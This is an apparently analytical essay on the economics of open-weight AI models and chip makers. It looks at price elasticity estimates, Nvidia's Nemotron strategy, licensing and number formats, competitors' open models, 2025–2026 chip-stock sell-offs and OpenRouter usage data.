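A closed lab can also cut its prices. On 30 July 2026, three weeks after launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the cheapest version, by about 80 per cent and the mid-range Terra by 20 per cent, but left the price of Sol, the most powerful version, unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentioned cheaper Chinese open-weight models as one source of pressure. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that companies with rising AI bills were limiting their use of the technology and looking for cheaper models.

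Suppose the closed lab in the example cuts its price from 10 to 8 and keeps all its customers. Its markup falls from 6 to 4, so its spending on training chips falls from 3 to 2 per unit of use. Total chip spending still rises if the price elasticity of demand is above about 0.69. Chip makers can therefore gain from open models even when customers stay with a closed one.

If the lab cuts its price because it needs less computing, the threshold is higher. If computing costs also fall by 20 per cent, the threshold is exactly 1. OpenAI attributed its price cuts to efficiency. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* cites, for example, software improvements that lowered the cost of serving a model by 20 per cent. That alone would not explain an 80 per cent price cut, so OpenAI must have made other savings, given up some of its markup, or both.

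### Whose chips run the models

Nvidia's sales depend on both total chip spending and its share of that spending. The Daily Upside cites estimates that Nvidia has about 90 per cent of the training market and 74 per cent of the inference market, the latter up from 66 per cent a year earlier. When users leave the closed model in the example, spending moves from training to inference, where Nvidia's share is smaller. With these shares, Nvidia would gain from a switch to the heavy model only if the elasticity exceeded about 0.94, compared with 0.81 for chip makers as a whole.

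But these are averages, and some closed labs rely much less on Nvidia. Demirer and colleagues note that Anthropic, for example, uses Amazon's chips. If Nvidia supplied half of the closed lab's chips and 90 per cent of the hosts', it would sell slightly more after a switch to the heavy model even if AI use stayed the same, because 90 per cent of 4 is 3.6, while half of 7 is 3.5.

Nvidia could also lose sales while total spending on chips rises. Suppose it supplied 80 per cent of the closed lab's chips and the elasticity were 1. Total spending would rise by a seventh, but Nvidia would sell less if it supplied less than 70 per cent of the hosts' chips.

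A competing chip maker can find customers more easily when models have open weights, because it can download a popular model, adapt it to its own chips and sell access to it. To run a closed model, it would need the lab's agreement. Cerebras and Groq, which both developed their own chips, have built businesses that mainly serve open models. A competitor's technology can also end up helping Nvidia. At its conference in March 2026, Nvidia presented its own plans for Groq's processors, according to The Next Platform.

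The Daily Upside also describes a slower effect that would favour Nvidia. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are investing in their own chips to depend less on Nvidia. If open models take some of these companies' income, they will have less to spend on those chips.

### Estimates of price elasticity

In most of these examples, chip makers gain if the elasticity is above some value between about 0.7 and 1. The published estimates fall on both sides of that range. Most use records from OpenRouter, including those in *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) and those by the two groups of economists already mentioned. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports what happened when OpenAI temporarily offered large discounts. Hull and Sattath found no estimate for the basic calculations that AI uses, so they collected studies of cloud computing.

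| Source | What the estimate compares | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Use of cheap and expensive models | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Use of different models, adjusted for ability | About 0.7 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Use of the same open model at different hosts | 1.11 |
| OpenRouter | Use of GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra before and during the discounts | About 1.1 and 1.9 (calculated from its figures) |
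| Hull and Sattath | Rental of cloud servers | 1.2 in 2013, about 0.5 to 0.94 in newer studies |

The lowest estimate is the least useful here. According to BestHub's *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*, Aubakirova and colleagues found that use is only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent higher when the price is 10 per cent lower. But expensive models also tend to be better, so unless a comparison adjusts for quality, customers who pay more for a better model will look as if they don't care about price.

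Other evidence also suggests that customers care a great deal about a model's ability. Tunguz (2025), an investor, quotes the study's conclusion that closed providers "retain pricing power for mission-critical applications". In its Economic Index report, Anthropic found that the tasks businesses used its models for most also tended to cost more. Anthropic's finding may only mean that the most valuable tasks need a lot of computing, and it does not show what the same businesses would do if the price of every task halved.

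Zhang and colleagues did adjust for ability, but their estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent range for the underlying price effect of 0.32 to 1.07. Sellers rarely change the price of an existing model, so the economists mostly had to compare different models. If the expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss, the true elasticity is higher than 0.7. The economists also say that 0.7 is hard to reconcile with profit-seeking, since a company whose customers respond so weakly could earn more by raising its prices. But when they used only price changes for the same model, their estimate fell to 0.36, with a wide margin of error.

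Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same open model from day to day, so that differences in ability would not affect the result. Their estimate of the elasticity was 0.55 before they adjusted for differences between models and 1.11 in their preferred version. However, a customer who moves to a cheaper host may use no more AI, and customers did not choose all of the moves, because OpenRouter's software can pick a host partly by price. The economists expect the elasticity of the whole market to be substantially smaller, and conclude that lower prices are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run.

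The discounts in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. For most of the period, OpenRouter's customers got 90 per cent off Luna and 60 per cent off Terra. Daily use of Luna rose to 13.8 times its earlier average and that of Terra to 5.6 times, while use of Sol, which had no discount at first, rose by only 11 per cent. The combined share of Luna and Terra in all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent, and about three quarters of that gain came from OpenAI's competitors.

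Much of the extra use probably came from people switching models, which adds little demand for chips if the models need similar amounts of computing. But competitors can lose share even if their use doesn't fall, and OpenRouter reports that use of models from outside OpenAI rose slightly during the discounts, so some of the extra use may have been new. Luna and Terra were less than three weeks old when the discounts began, so their use might have grown quickly anyway. Average use of the two models was 38 per cent higher in the six days after the discounts ended than during them.

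None of these studies measures how much total use of AI rises when AI in general gets cheaper, the elasticity that matters most to a chip maker. In the short run, this elasticity is probably lower than the estimates that include switching between models or hosts. If it were 0.7, a switch to the heavy model would raise inference spending by 62 per cent but lower total chip spending by 7 per cent. So open models could reduce chip makers' sales at first if closed labs cut training when they lose income.

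Over several years the elasticity could be much higher, because companies need time to find uses for AI and build products around it. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, while the price of a given level of ability fell by about 71 per cent a year. If the fall in price had caused all the growth, the elasticity would be almost 3. But OpenRouter was also gaining customers, and models were becoming capable of new kinds of work, so the true figure must be lower.

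Some researchers expect demand to keep growing as prices fall. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) predicts an elasticity above 1 for AI inference, because lower prices make new applications worthwhile. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for reasoning models has no natural limit as long as more computing gives better answers. The companies that Ars Technica describes had reached the limits of their budgets, but a company that rations AI because of its cost is likely to use more when the price falls.

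Chip makers can benefit from this extra demand only as fast as they can meet it. In *There's not enough AI* (August 2026), Tunguz quoted Huang as saying that cloud providers' GPUs were "sold out". During a shortage, extra demand from users of open models raises the price of chips more than the number sold, which makes AI more expensive and discourages some of the new use. A cancelled order from a closed lab also hurts a chip maker less, because another customer is waiting for the chips.

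## What chip sellers say and do about open models

Nvidia's executives say openly that they expect free models to increase the company's sales. They mention security too, but before July 2026 they usually treated it as an extra benefit. Nvidia also trains and publishes its own models. It tunes them for its chips but lets people run them on other companies' chips, and it publishes much of the training data.

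### The reasons Huang and Catanzaro give

In Axios' written account of its July interview, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), Huang says "Free AI should be great for hardware." He expects cheap open models to bring in people and businesses that have never used AI, and expects many of them to pay later for closed services because those are more convenient and reliable. His remark about selling "a lot more NVIDIA computers" makes the same argument but does not appear in the written account.

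Huang was addressing investors. Shares in Nvidia and other chip makers had fallen partly because Kimi K3 made investors fear that cheaper, more efficient models would need fewer data centres. He told Axios that Wall Street had "misunderstood the impact of Kimi". His remark is good evidence of what he expects open models to do for sales, but he could also support them for other reasons.

In the same interview, Huang argued that outside researchers can find weaknesses in open models and build defences. He also wanted Anthropic to offer Mythos, its restricted model with strong hacking abilities, to everyone "as a service". Anthropic would still keep the weights secret, so Huang was arguing for wide access to powerful AI of any kind. This position fits both a belief that wide access improves security and a desire to sell more chips.

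Bryan Catanzaro, one of three vice presidents in charge of Nvidia's Nemotron models, gave a fuller explanation to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in January 2026. In Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, he says that Nvidia needs to train models to design chips. Its engineers must decide which calculations to speed up, so they need to know, for example, how low a numerical precision models can tolerate, or whether models can skip many calculations. AI labs answer such questions through expensive experiments and keep the results secret, so Nvidia can't just ask its customers.

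His second reason is that Nvidia can sell more when more people build with AI. He told Lambert, "This is actually a business decision," and said charity had nothing to do with it.

The need to design chips explains why Nvidia trains models, but not why it gives them away. Catanzaro argued in an interview with the newsletter ByteByteGo, which wrote its article with Nvidia's help, that developers can easily fool themselves about a model nobody else uses. He added that publishing models keeps Nvidia's researchers in touch with people elsewhere. But Nvidia could get some of this feedback by selling access to a closed model, so the hope of attracting future customers better explains why it publishes its models.

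Nvidia has used this approach before. In 2006 its chief scientist visited Berkeley to promote CUDA, the software that lets programmers use Nvidia's chips for general-purpose computing. Catanzaro, then a graduate student, rewrote part of a machine-learning program in about 15 minutes and found that it ran 200 times faster than on an ordinary processor. Six years later, academics used Nvidia chips to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom. Catanzaro hopes that Nemotron will help today's students make a similar discovery.

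On Interconnects, Lambert suggested that Nvidia benefits when researchers work on its chips rather than AMD's. Catanzaro replied that Nvidia was not trying to prevent competition but was "very self-interested in staying engaged with the community".

ByteByteGo describes safety as a "side benefit" of openness, because more people can look for problems. In Nvidia's September 2025 podcast episode *What Open Source Teaches Us About Making AI Better*, Catanzaro said that businesses find it harder to trust a technology if they don't know what is in it. He added that they can run Nemotron without an internet connection and protect their data with their existing security measures. Nvidia was therefore already making its security argument before the dispute over K3, though it gave the argument far more prominence then.

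### What Nvidia tells investors

In its February 2026 annual report, Nvidia mentioned the rise of open models mainly as a danger. In *Management's Discussion and Analysis*, the section that explains the year's results, the company warned that open-source AI could reduce demand for its products if developers ran it on competitors' platforms. But in the description of its business, Nvidia wrote that it had sped up the release of its own open models "in support of market development".

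Nvidia (2026) repeated the warning about competitors in its report for the quarter to 26 April. In its next report, filed on 26 August, Nvidia (2026) kept the warning and added that demand for open-source models "promotes use of our products worldwide". It also told investors that rules limiting its support for other companies' models could seriously affect its business. The White House had been discussing restrictions on Chinese models weeks earlier.

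These statements are stronger evidence than an interview, because investors can sue a company that misleads them in its filings. None of the passages mentions security, but companies write these reports to tell shareholders about money, so the omission is weak evidence of what else Nvidia's executives care about.

Nvidia makes the commercial argument more bluntly in its marketing. In a brochure for its March 2026 conference, it quoted the consulting firm Bain & Company: "Open ecosystems drive hardware adoption."

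### How much Nvidia spends

Wired reported in March 2026 that Nvidia planned to spend $26 billion on open models over five years. The Next Platform wrote that Nvidia had confirmed Wired's figure, but printed it as $26 million. That must be a misprint. Catanzaro estimates that about 500 people work on Nemotron more or less full-time, and $26 million over five years would pay each of them about $10,000 a year, with nothing left for computing.

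At $5.2 billion a year, the programme is expensive but small beside Nvidia's sales. In the six months to 26 July 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $177.8 billion and a gross margin of 75 per cent, which means that it kept 75 cents of each dollar after the direct costs of its products. To recover $5.2 billion at that margin, it needs extra sales of

5.2 / 0.75 = $6.9 billion a year,

or about 2 per cent of its revenue at the current rate. The programme could therefore pay for itself even if open models had only a slight effect on demand, and less than that if it also leads to better chips.

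Nvidia may be spending more than the five-year plan suggests. *Nvidia bets on open models to lift GPU usage* (Liang, 2026) reports that Nvidia recently paid $6 billion to license technology from the AI developer Poolside and hire about 100 of its engineers. That is more than the plan's average annual spending.

### What comes with Nemotron 3

Nvidia began releasing the Nemotron 3 family in December 2025. The smallest language model, Nano, has 31.6 billion parameters and uses about 3.2 billion of them per token. Super, released in March 2026, has 120 billion and uses 12 billion per token. Ultra is the largest, and other versions handle images, audio and live conversation.

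Nvidia designed its Nemotron 3 models to need relatively little computing. Most language models use attention, which compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the work. Nemotron 3 replaces most attention layers with Mamba layers, which process the text once and keep a summary of fixed size, so doubling the text only doubles their work. The remaining attention layers let the model look up exact details that the summary has lost.

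Making models more efficient may not hurt a chip maker if people respond by using AI much more, and Nvidia is betting that they will. As an example of the savings, Jonathan Cohen, another Nvidia vice president, said on the company's podcast that a model that reaches an equally good answer with 2,000 tokens instead of 10,000 is five times as fast.

Besides the weights, Nvidia also publishes the training data, the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from its own attempts), and the recipes for repeating the work, according to ByteByteGo. Few companies publish their main training data, which exposes them to legal claims, for example over copyright. Catanzaro said Nvidia had been "a little gun-shy" about such releases in the past. Nvidia can share more than most AI developers because, as he told Interconnects, "the model is not the thing that runs our business".

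In its technical description of Nemotron 3, Nvidia promises to release only the training data it has the right to redistribute, so outsiders cannot repeat the training exactly. Cohen was therefore slightly too generous in saying that they have everything they need to reproduce Nvidia's work and can leave out any data they object to. They can still search most of the data for poisoned documents, which nobody outside Moonshot or Z.ai can do for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. On this point, Nvidia's conduct supports the security argument better than the July open letter does, because the letter asks governments to protect open weights whether or not developers publish their data.

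Nvidia also relies on other developers' open models. Its *Open Secret* credits Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1 with helping the company improve or create training data, and names Meta's Llama as the basis of an earlier Nemotron family. Nvidia therefore has a reason to oppose restrictions on Chinese models besides selling chips to their users.

### What ties users to Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's licence for its open models lets people run them on any company's chips. The company used to write its own licences for these models but has moved to OpenMDW, which the Linux Foundation designed for AI. OpenMDW also lets people use, change and redistribute the weights, data and code.

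The number format links the models more closely to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia trained the larger Nemotron 3 models in NVFP4, the four-bit format it also used for its version of GLM-5.2. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so NVFP4 gives each block of 16 numbers a shared scale, which lets the same values represent large numbers in one block and small ones in another. Including the scales, the format uses about 4.5 bits per number.

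Most developers train at higher precision and compress the model afterwards, which can make it less accurate. Nvidia trained in four bits from the start because it knew its upcoming Blackwell chips would do four-bit arithmetic very quickly. Nvidia says its work on Nemotron led to the four-bit format, which is now influencing the design of later chips.

Super's 120 billion parameters take up roughly 68 gigabytes in NVFP4 and 240 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits. A user whose chips cannot handle NVFP4 efficiently can convert the weights to another format, but may need several times as much memory or lose some accuracy. AMD's recent chips also support four-bit arithmetic, in a slightly different format.

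| Part of the release | Use with other companies' chips |
|---|---|
| Licence | No restriction |
| Training data and recipes | Usable with any hardware |
| Weights at 16 bits | Usable with suitable software |
| Weights in NVFP4 | Usable after conversion, often with more memory or some loss of accuracy |
| Nvidia's training software | Built for Nvidia's chips and hard to move |

The training software probably matters most in the long run. Catanzaro helped start Megatron, a program for training very large models. Other companies had claimed that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, could only be made without Nvidia, and he told Interconnects that he wanted to show how well Nvidia's systems could train them. Many start-ups now use Megatron, and a team that has built its methods around it would have to rewrite and retest a lot of code to switch chips.

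Catanzaro wants every compressed version of a new Nemotron model to be available and fast on release day, because any friction puts developers off. Friction can also keep customers on Nvidia's chips without Nvidia forbidding them anything. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on Nvidia chips and could save 20 per cent by switching to a competitor's. If adapting its software costs $300,000, the company needs 18 months to recover the money, and a better model may come out before then.

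### Safety tools and missing safety tests

Nvidia publishes several tools for making AI systems safer. The Next Platform describes Nvidia models that detect unsafe text and images. It also describes NemoClaw, which adds security and privacy controls to OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that has worried security specialists. Nvidia also maintains garak, a free program that tries known attacks on a language model and reports which ones work. The security company CrowdStrike is building Nvidia's Nemotron into a system that lets security teams create their own AI agents.

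Attackers can run the models without these tools. To estimate how much a release helps them, Nvidia would need to fine-tune the model for misuse and test it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The accounts of Nemotron 3 in The Next Platform and ByteByteGo do not mention such a test. Nvidia has published a general procedure for assessing the risks of advanced models, but it does not show what a particular model can do.

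The danger from Nemotron 3 is probably small, because attackers have had better options, such as GLM-5.2. But defenders could download GLM-5.2 too, so Nemotron may improve their security mainly through its published data and its American origin, which matters to organisations that cannot use Chinese models. Nvidia will have a much stronger reason to publish misuse tests with its next models if they are as good as it hopes.

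Nvidia's earlier Open Model License ended a user's rights if the user disabled a model's safety guardrails without adding comparable ones. OpenMDW, which replaced it, has no such condition. Dropping the condition makes little difference to security, since criminals ignore licences, and it helps defenders whose legitimate work requires removing a model's refusals.

### A hedge against the closed labs' own chips

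Nvidia's largest customers are also potential competitors. Google trains its models on its own TPUs, Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and OpenAI is developing a chip with Broadcom. These companies buy enough computing to justify the cost of designing a chip or adapting their software to an unfamiliar one. A hospital or small software company that wants to run an open model usually rents whatever chips a host offers, and most offer Nvidia's. In its results for the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia said that four such hosts, including Together AI and Fireworks AI, had cut costs by up to 90 per cent by running open models on Blackwell.

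Supporting open models can therefore limit Nvidia's losses if its big customers leave. Nvidia divides its data-centre customers into two groups. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, the large public clouds and consumer internet companies spent $48.7 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. Smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses spent $40.3 billion, up 138 per cent over the same period. If the first group moved a fifth of its spending to its own chips, Nvidia would lose about $9.7 billion a quarter. To replace that, sales to the second group would have to grow by 24 per cent, and they grew by 25 per cent in that quarter alone.

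But the second group includes more than users of open models, because smaller AI clouds also rent chips to closed labs and to the large clouds. The groups can also change. When Nvidia reclassified one company, the second group's reported sales for the previous quarter fell from $37.4 billion to $32.2 billion. The figures show that Nvidia has a large market beyond the biggest clouds, but not how much of it depends on open weights.

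Besides offering free models, Nvidia supports this market through a scheme it introduced in 2026. Smaller clouds buy its equipment, and Nvidia promises to rent computing from them, usually for six years. The clouds can sell that capacity to other customers instead if they get a better price. These promises totalled $36 billion by 26 July. Nvidia said the scheme would help start-ups, research organisations and governments get access to its systems. Governments are also potential users of Nemotron, because many want AI that a foreign company cannot withdraw. Nvidia reports that companies and research institutions in Japan are already using Nemotron to build specialised models.

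Nvidia has also put a lot of money into closed labs. It has announced investments in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and those investments would lose part of their value if open models ruined the labs' business. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds, including AI developers that buy its products. It invested another $18.6 billion over the next three months. By late July, its shareholdings in all companies came to $99 billion.

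In August 2026 Nvidia also agreed to guarantee OpenAI's lease payments at a planned data-centre site in Ohio. If OpenAI fails to pay, Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion, four times the budget reported for open models. Nvidia does not expect to pay this, and its exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. With limited exceptions, the site will contain only Nvidia's computing equipment for 20 years, which is a much stronger tie than anything in Nemotron's licence. Nvidia can bind a closed lab by contract because it is dealing with one large company, but it has no such contract with the thousands of people who download an open model, so it has to rely on convenience to keep them using its chips.

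Nvidia's support for open models looks more like a way to profit whichever kind of model people choose than an attempt to defeat closed labs. It also gives Nvidia some protection if one side does badly. If open models take customers from OpenAI, Nvidia may sell more to the companies that host those models but lose money on its OpenAI shares and its guarantee.

### Other hardware companies

Several competitors also publish models, with different connections to their chips:

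| Company | AI chips | Open-weight models | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Ascend | Pangu | Designed for efficient use of Ascend chips |
| Google | TPU | Gemma | Runs on TPUs and on Nvidia's chips |
| Amazon | Trainium | Ergo | Amazon rents out its own chips and Nvidia's |
| AMD | Instinct | Instella | Trained on Instinct chips |
| Intel | Gaudi | NeuralChat | A Mistral model that Intel fine-tuned on Gaudi chips |

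Huawei's case is closest to the critics' account of Nvidia. In June 2025, it published two Pangu models with software for running them on its Ascend chips, and described the release as part of its Ascend strategy. The larger model, which has 72 billion parameters, divides its experts into equal groups and activates the same number in each group for every token. If each group runs on a different chip, the chips share the work equally and none has to wait for the others. Developers outside China had little experience with Ascend, so Huawei needed to give them a reason to try it. Huawei also restricted access itself, with a licence that forbids use of the model in the European Union.

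Google earns money from chips too, but it keeps its best models, Gemini, closed. Its open Gemma models are smaller, and it advertised Gemma 3 as able to run on a single GPU or TPU. Selling computing was evidently not enough reason for Google to give up its income from Gemini, while Nvidia has no comparable business to protect.

Amazon sells access to closed and open models, has invested heavily in Anthropic and designs Trainium chips. The Rundown AI reported that Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026 and presented the model as an American alternative to Chinese ones. Amazon also remains a major Nvidia customer. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), executives announced that Amazon would install two million more Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028 and offer Nemotron through its cloud services. Amazon can earn money from an open model whether it runs on Trainium or Nvidia chips, so Ergo's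 release does not have to favour Trainium.

AMD and Intel have published much smaller models. AMD's Instella has 3 billion parameters, and AMD released the model's data and training code to show that Instinct chips could train a language model from scratch. Intel also publishes compressed versions of other developers' models. A company with a small share of the chip market may gain more from adapting a popular open model than from training its own, because customers already want the popular one.

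Selling chips makes it cheaper for a company to give models away, but it does not determine how much the company will publish. Google has chips and a successful closed model, and the model it gives away is weaker than the closed one. Huawei and Nvidia earn little from selling models and have more to gain by attracting developers to their hardware.

### Developers that sell no chips

Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral have published some of the best open-weight models. None of them makes chips, so they must have reasons other than chip sales.

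A developer that publishes its weights lets other hosts compete for its customers. It can still earn more if the release attracts enough new users. Suppose total use of the model grows by a factor of *g*, and the developer keeps a share *s* of it at the same price and cost. Its income rises if

*s* × *g* > 1.

If use triples, a developer that keeps 40 per cent of it earns a fifth more, while one that keeps 30 per cent earns a tenth less. Moonshot's licence improves its odds of earning more, because large hosts must reach an agreement with it before selling access to K3.

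Releasing open weights is likely to increase use more for a little-known company than for OpenAI, which already has a huge number of customers. The increase may be especially large for Chinese developers. Many American companies would refuse to send confidential data to a service in Beijing, but some will run a Chinese model on their own machines or pay an American company to host it. Open weights therefore give these developers customers they could hardly reach otherwise, partly because those customers worry about security.

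DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a less commercial explanation for releasing open models in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said that keeping a model closed would protect a company's lead only briefly, and that publishing research earned respect and helped attract talent. DeepSeek grew out of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, so it has had less need than most start-ups to earn money from its models quickly. The Chinese government also encourages open-source AI, which gives all three Chinese developers a political reason to publish.

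Z.ai and Mistral sell help with self-hosting. Before Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, it earned most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own systems. Mistral sells to European businesses and governments that want to control their data. These companies offer an open model as a free sample and charge for support, adaptation or a stronger version.

Some of these developers still have ties to chip makers. Nvidia is an investor in Mistral, and the two companies are jointly developing an open model that Nvidia plans to use as the basis for Nemotron 4. Mistral's partners in Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition include Perplexity, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to The Next Platform. But Mistral was publishing weights before Nvidia invested, so the investment cannot explain why Mistral started publishing them.

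The Chinese developers' connection with Nvidia is harder to establish. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports that White House officials accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips and that the Commerce Department was investigating possible breaches of the export rules for Blackwell. Nvidia earns very little from its permitted sales of advanced chips in China. The H200, an older model, brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. Nvidia's commercial interest in Chinese open models therefore depends much more on people outside China who run them on its chips. Huang put this in national terms in his December testimony to the Senate, saying that America benefits when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

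When a customer leaves Moonshot's service to run its K3 model on rented chips, Moonshot earns nothing directly unless the host owes it a share. Nvidia earns money whichever host the customer chooses, as long as the host uses Nvidia chips. Nvidia can therefore benefit from open models without persuading anyone to publish them, and most of the strongest ones would probably exist without its support.

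Nvidia's support for open models may last longer than other companies'. Lambert recalled in his interview with Catanzaro that Mark Zuckerberg had made an excellent case for open models at Meta and then changed his mind. Lambert thinks Nvidia has an unusually durable reason to continue. A security team that depends on regular updates to an open model may be safer with a supplier that has a commercial motive.

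## Have open models increased chip sales?

Nvidia's quarterly revenue has almost tripled since January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1. People now use open models far more, but closed labs were also buying enormous numbers of chips, and the published figures do not separate these two sources of demand. Chip sales have not fallen, though investors have twice feared they would.

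### Two sell-offs

A week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent in one day, erasing almost $600 billion in market value. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, cost less than $6 million in rented computing. That figure excluded staff, earlier experiments and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. Investors still concluded that labs might need far fewer chips than planned.

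Nvidia's shares regained most of the loss within a month, fell again that spring when US tariffs alarmed investors across the market, and reached a new record in June 2025. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, links the recovery to the billions of dollars that OpenAI, Anthropic and others then promised to invest in AI.

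Liang writes in *How Nvidia is leveraging DeepSeek R1 surge to cement hardware–model domination* that Huang says R1 itself increased demand for training, chips and energy. This is plausible because R1 reasons at length before answering, which takes more computing per answer. But OpenAI had released a closed reasoning model months earlier, so some of that demand would have come without R1.

Investors sold chip shares again in July 2026. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip makers, fell about 10 per cent in the week when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. According to InternetUA, investors reasoned that customers might need fewer expensive GPUs than the market had expected if Chinese models that need less computing could compete with American ones at a lower price. It says Chinese developers usually design such models because they have limited access to advanced chips.

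K3 probably explains only part of that fall. Moonshot announced the model on a Thursday, so the losses of the previous three days had other causes. The index was also about 12 per cent below its June record before the week began. The Next Web's *The AI chip trade cracked this week* (2026) reported a 12 per cent loss in two sessions at the start of July. Advisor Perspectives' *Momentum Trade Moves into Bear Market Territory* (2026) found no single cause for the fall in the week of K3's announcement, and suggested that investors were leaving an overcrowded trade. Morningstar's *Chip Selloff Deepens As Investors Rotate Away From Tech Stocks* also mentioned a jump in oil prices as the ceasefire between the United States and Iran weakened.

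The companies that lost most in July were not those with the most to fear from K3. *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* (Vlastelica, 2026) reports that the index fell 21 per cent that month, its worst since October 2008. Intel lost 35 per cent and the memory maker Micron 29 per cent, but Nvidia's shares rose. Investors who thought cheap models would reduce demand for GPUs should have sold Nvidia first. K3 also needs a great deal of memory, so it gave them little reason to sell Micron. Vlastelica lists cheaper open models among investors' worries, along with doubts about how long technology companies can keep up their spending. Many investors were also taking profits on shares that had doubled or tripled.

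Chip shares have not recovered this time. The SOX index closed at 9,362 on 4 December 2026, 36 per cent below its June record (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). It had fallen more than 10 per cent in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that it had done so two months in a row (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*).

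The fall on 4 December followed a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, almost 20 per cent below the company's target. Ehsan points out that income from AI software pays for data centres, so one large lab's difficulties can affect every chip maker. OpenAI may be losing some customers to open models, but it may also be losing some to Anthropic.

### Nvidia's revenue since R1

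The figures below start with the quarter that ended just before the first sell-off. Fortune (2025) reported the other 2025 figures, and Nvidia announced the latest on 17 November 2026.

| Quarter ending | Total revenue ($ billion) | Data-centre revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 39.3 | 35.6 |
| July 2025 | 46.7 | 41 |
| October 2025 | 57.0 | 51.2 |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | 107.6 |

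Nvidia's total revenue doubled in the last year. The company expects almost $130 billion in the following quarter (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). It also raised its growth forecast for the financial year that starts in early 2027 from 70 to about 75 per cent (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

Investors who sold in January 2025 because they expected efficient models to shrink the market were wrong, at least for the next two years. It is too early to say whether those who sold in July 2026 were also wrong, because share prices depend on profits many years ahead and customers planned much of today's spending before K3 existed.

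Nvidia's growth is also poor evidence that open models help chip makers, because its other customers were expanding too. In late July, Amazon and Microsoft reaffirmed plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI over the next year. The Ohio site where Nvidia is guaranteeing OpenAI's rent will have about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity, according to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a report on Nvidia's November call with investors. Nvidia would probably have grown quickly even if every developer had kept its weights secret.

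Revenue is a poor measure of demand during a shortage, because demand created by a popular open model may not raise revenue until later quarters. On the call, an analyst asked how Nvidia divides its chips among customers while demand exceeds supply. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, who was standing in for Huang as chief executive, replied that Nvidia checks whether a customer has the money and a data centre ready for the equipment. Nvidia's purchase commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly for memory, so it clearly expects to sell many more chips, but the commitments do not show which models customers will run on those chips.

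### How much AI use goes to open models

On OpenRouter, open models have overtaken closed ones by a wide margin. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts their share of tokens at 31 per cent in the first week of December 2025 and 78 per cent in the week of 23 November 2026. Combining those shares with the weekly totals gives the following:

| Tokens per week | December 2025 | November 2026 | Increase |
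|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 1.7 trillion | 195 trillion | 116 times |
| Closed models | 3.7 trillion | 55 trillion | 15 times |
| All models | 5.4 trillion | 250 trillion | 46 times |

Use of closed models on OpenRouter grew 15-fold, so open models cannot simply have replaced them. Closed-model use might have grown even more without that competition.

Almost three quarters of the money still goes to closed models, so their users pay roughly eight to ten times as much per token. A chip maker would want to know open models' share of the computing, which probably lies between their share of the money and their share of the tokens. It is likely to be less than 78 per cent, their share of the tokens, if open models need less computing per token than closed models do. But it is likely to be more than a quarter, because markup is a larger part of the price of a closed model.

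The number of tokens has also grown faster than the computing needed to process them. AI agents sent 79 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in November, up from 19 per cent in December 2025. At each step of a task, an agent sends its earlier instructions and results back to the model. The host can keep the processed text in a cache and reuse it, which takes far less computing than processing it again. On average, customers pay almost eight times as much for an uncached input token as for a cached one, and 28 times as much for an output token as for a cached input token. At those prices, if 99 per cent of an agent's tokens are input, as in October, and nine tenths of that input comes from the cache, the agent's work costs about a quarter of what it would without caching.

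OpenRouter is also a very small part of the market. In the week of 9 November, the average price per million tokens was 12 cents for agents and 41 cents for human users. At those rates, the week's 182 trillion tokens cost about $33 million, or $1.7 billion a year, of which perhaps $450 million went to open models. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in more than twice that $450 million every day.

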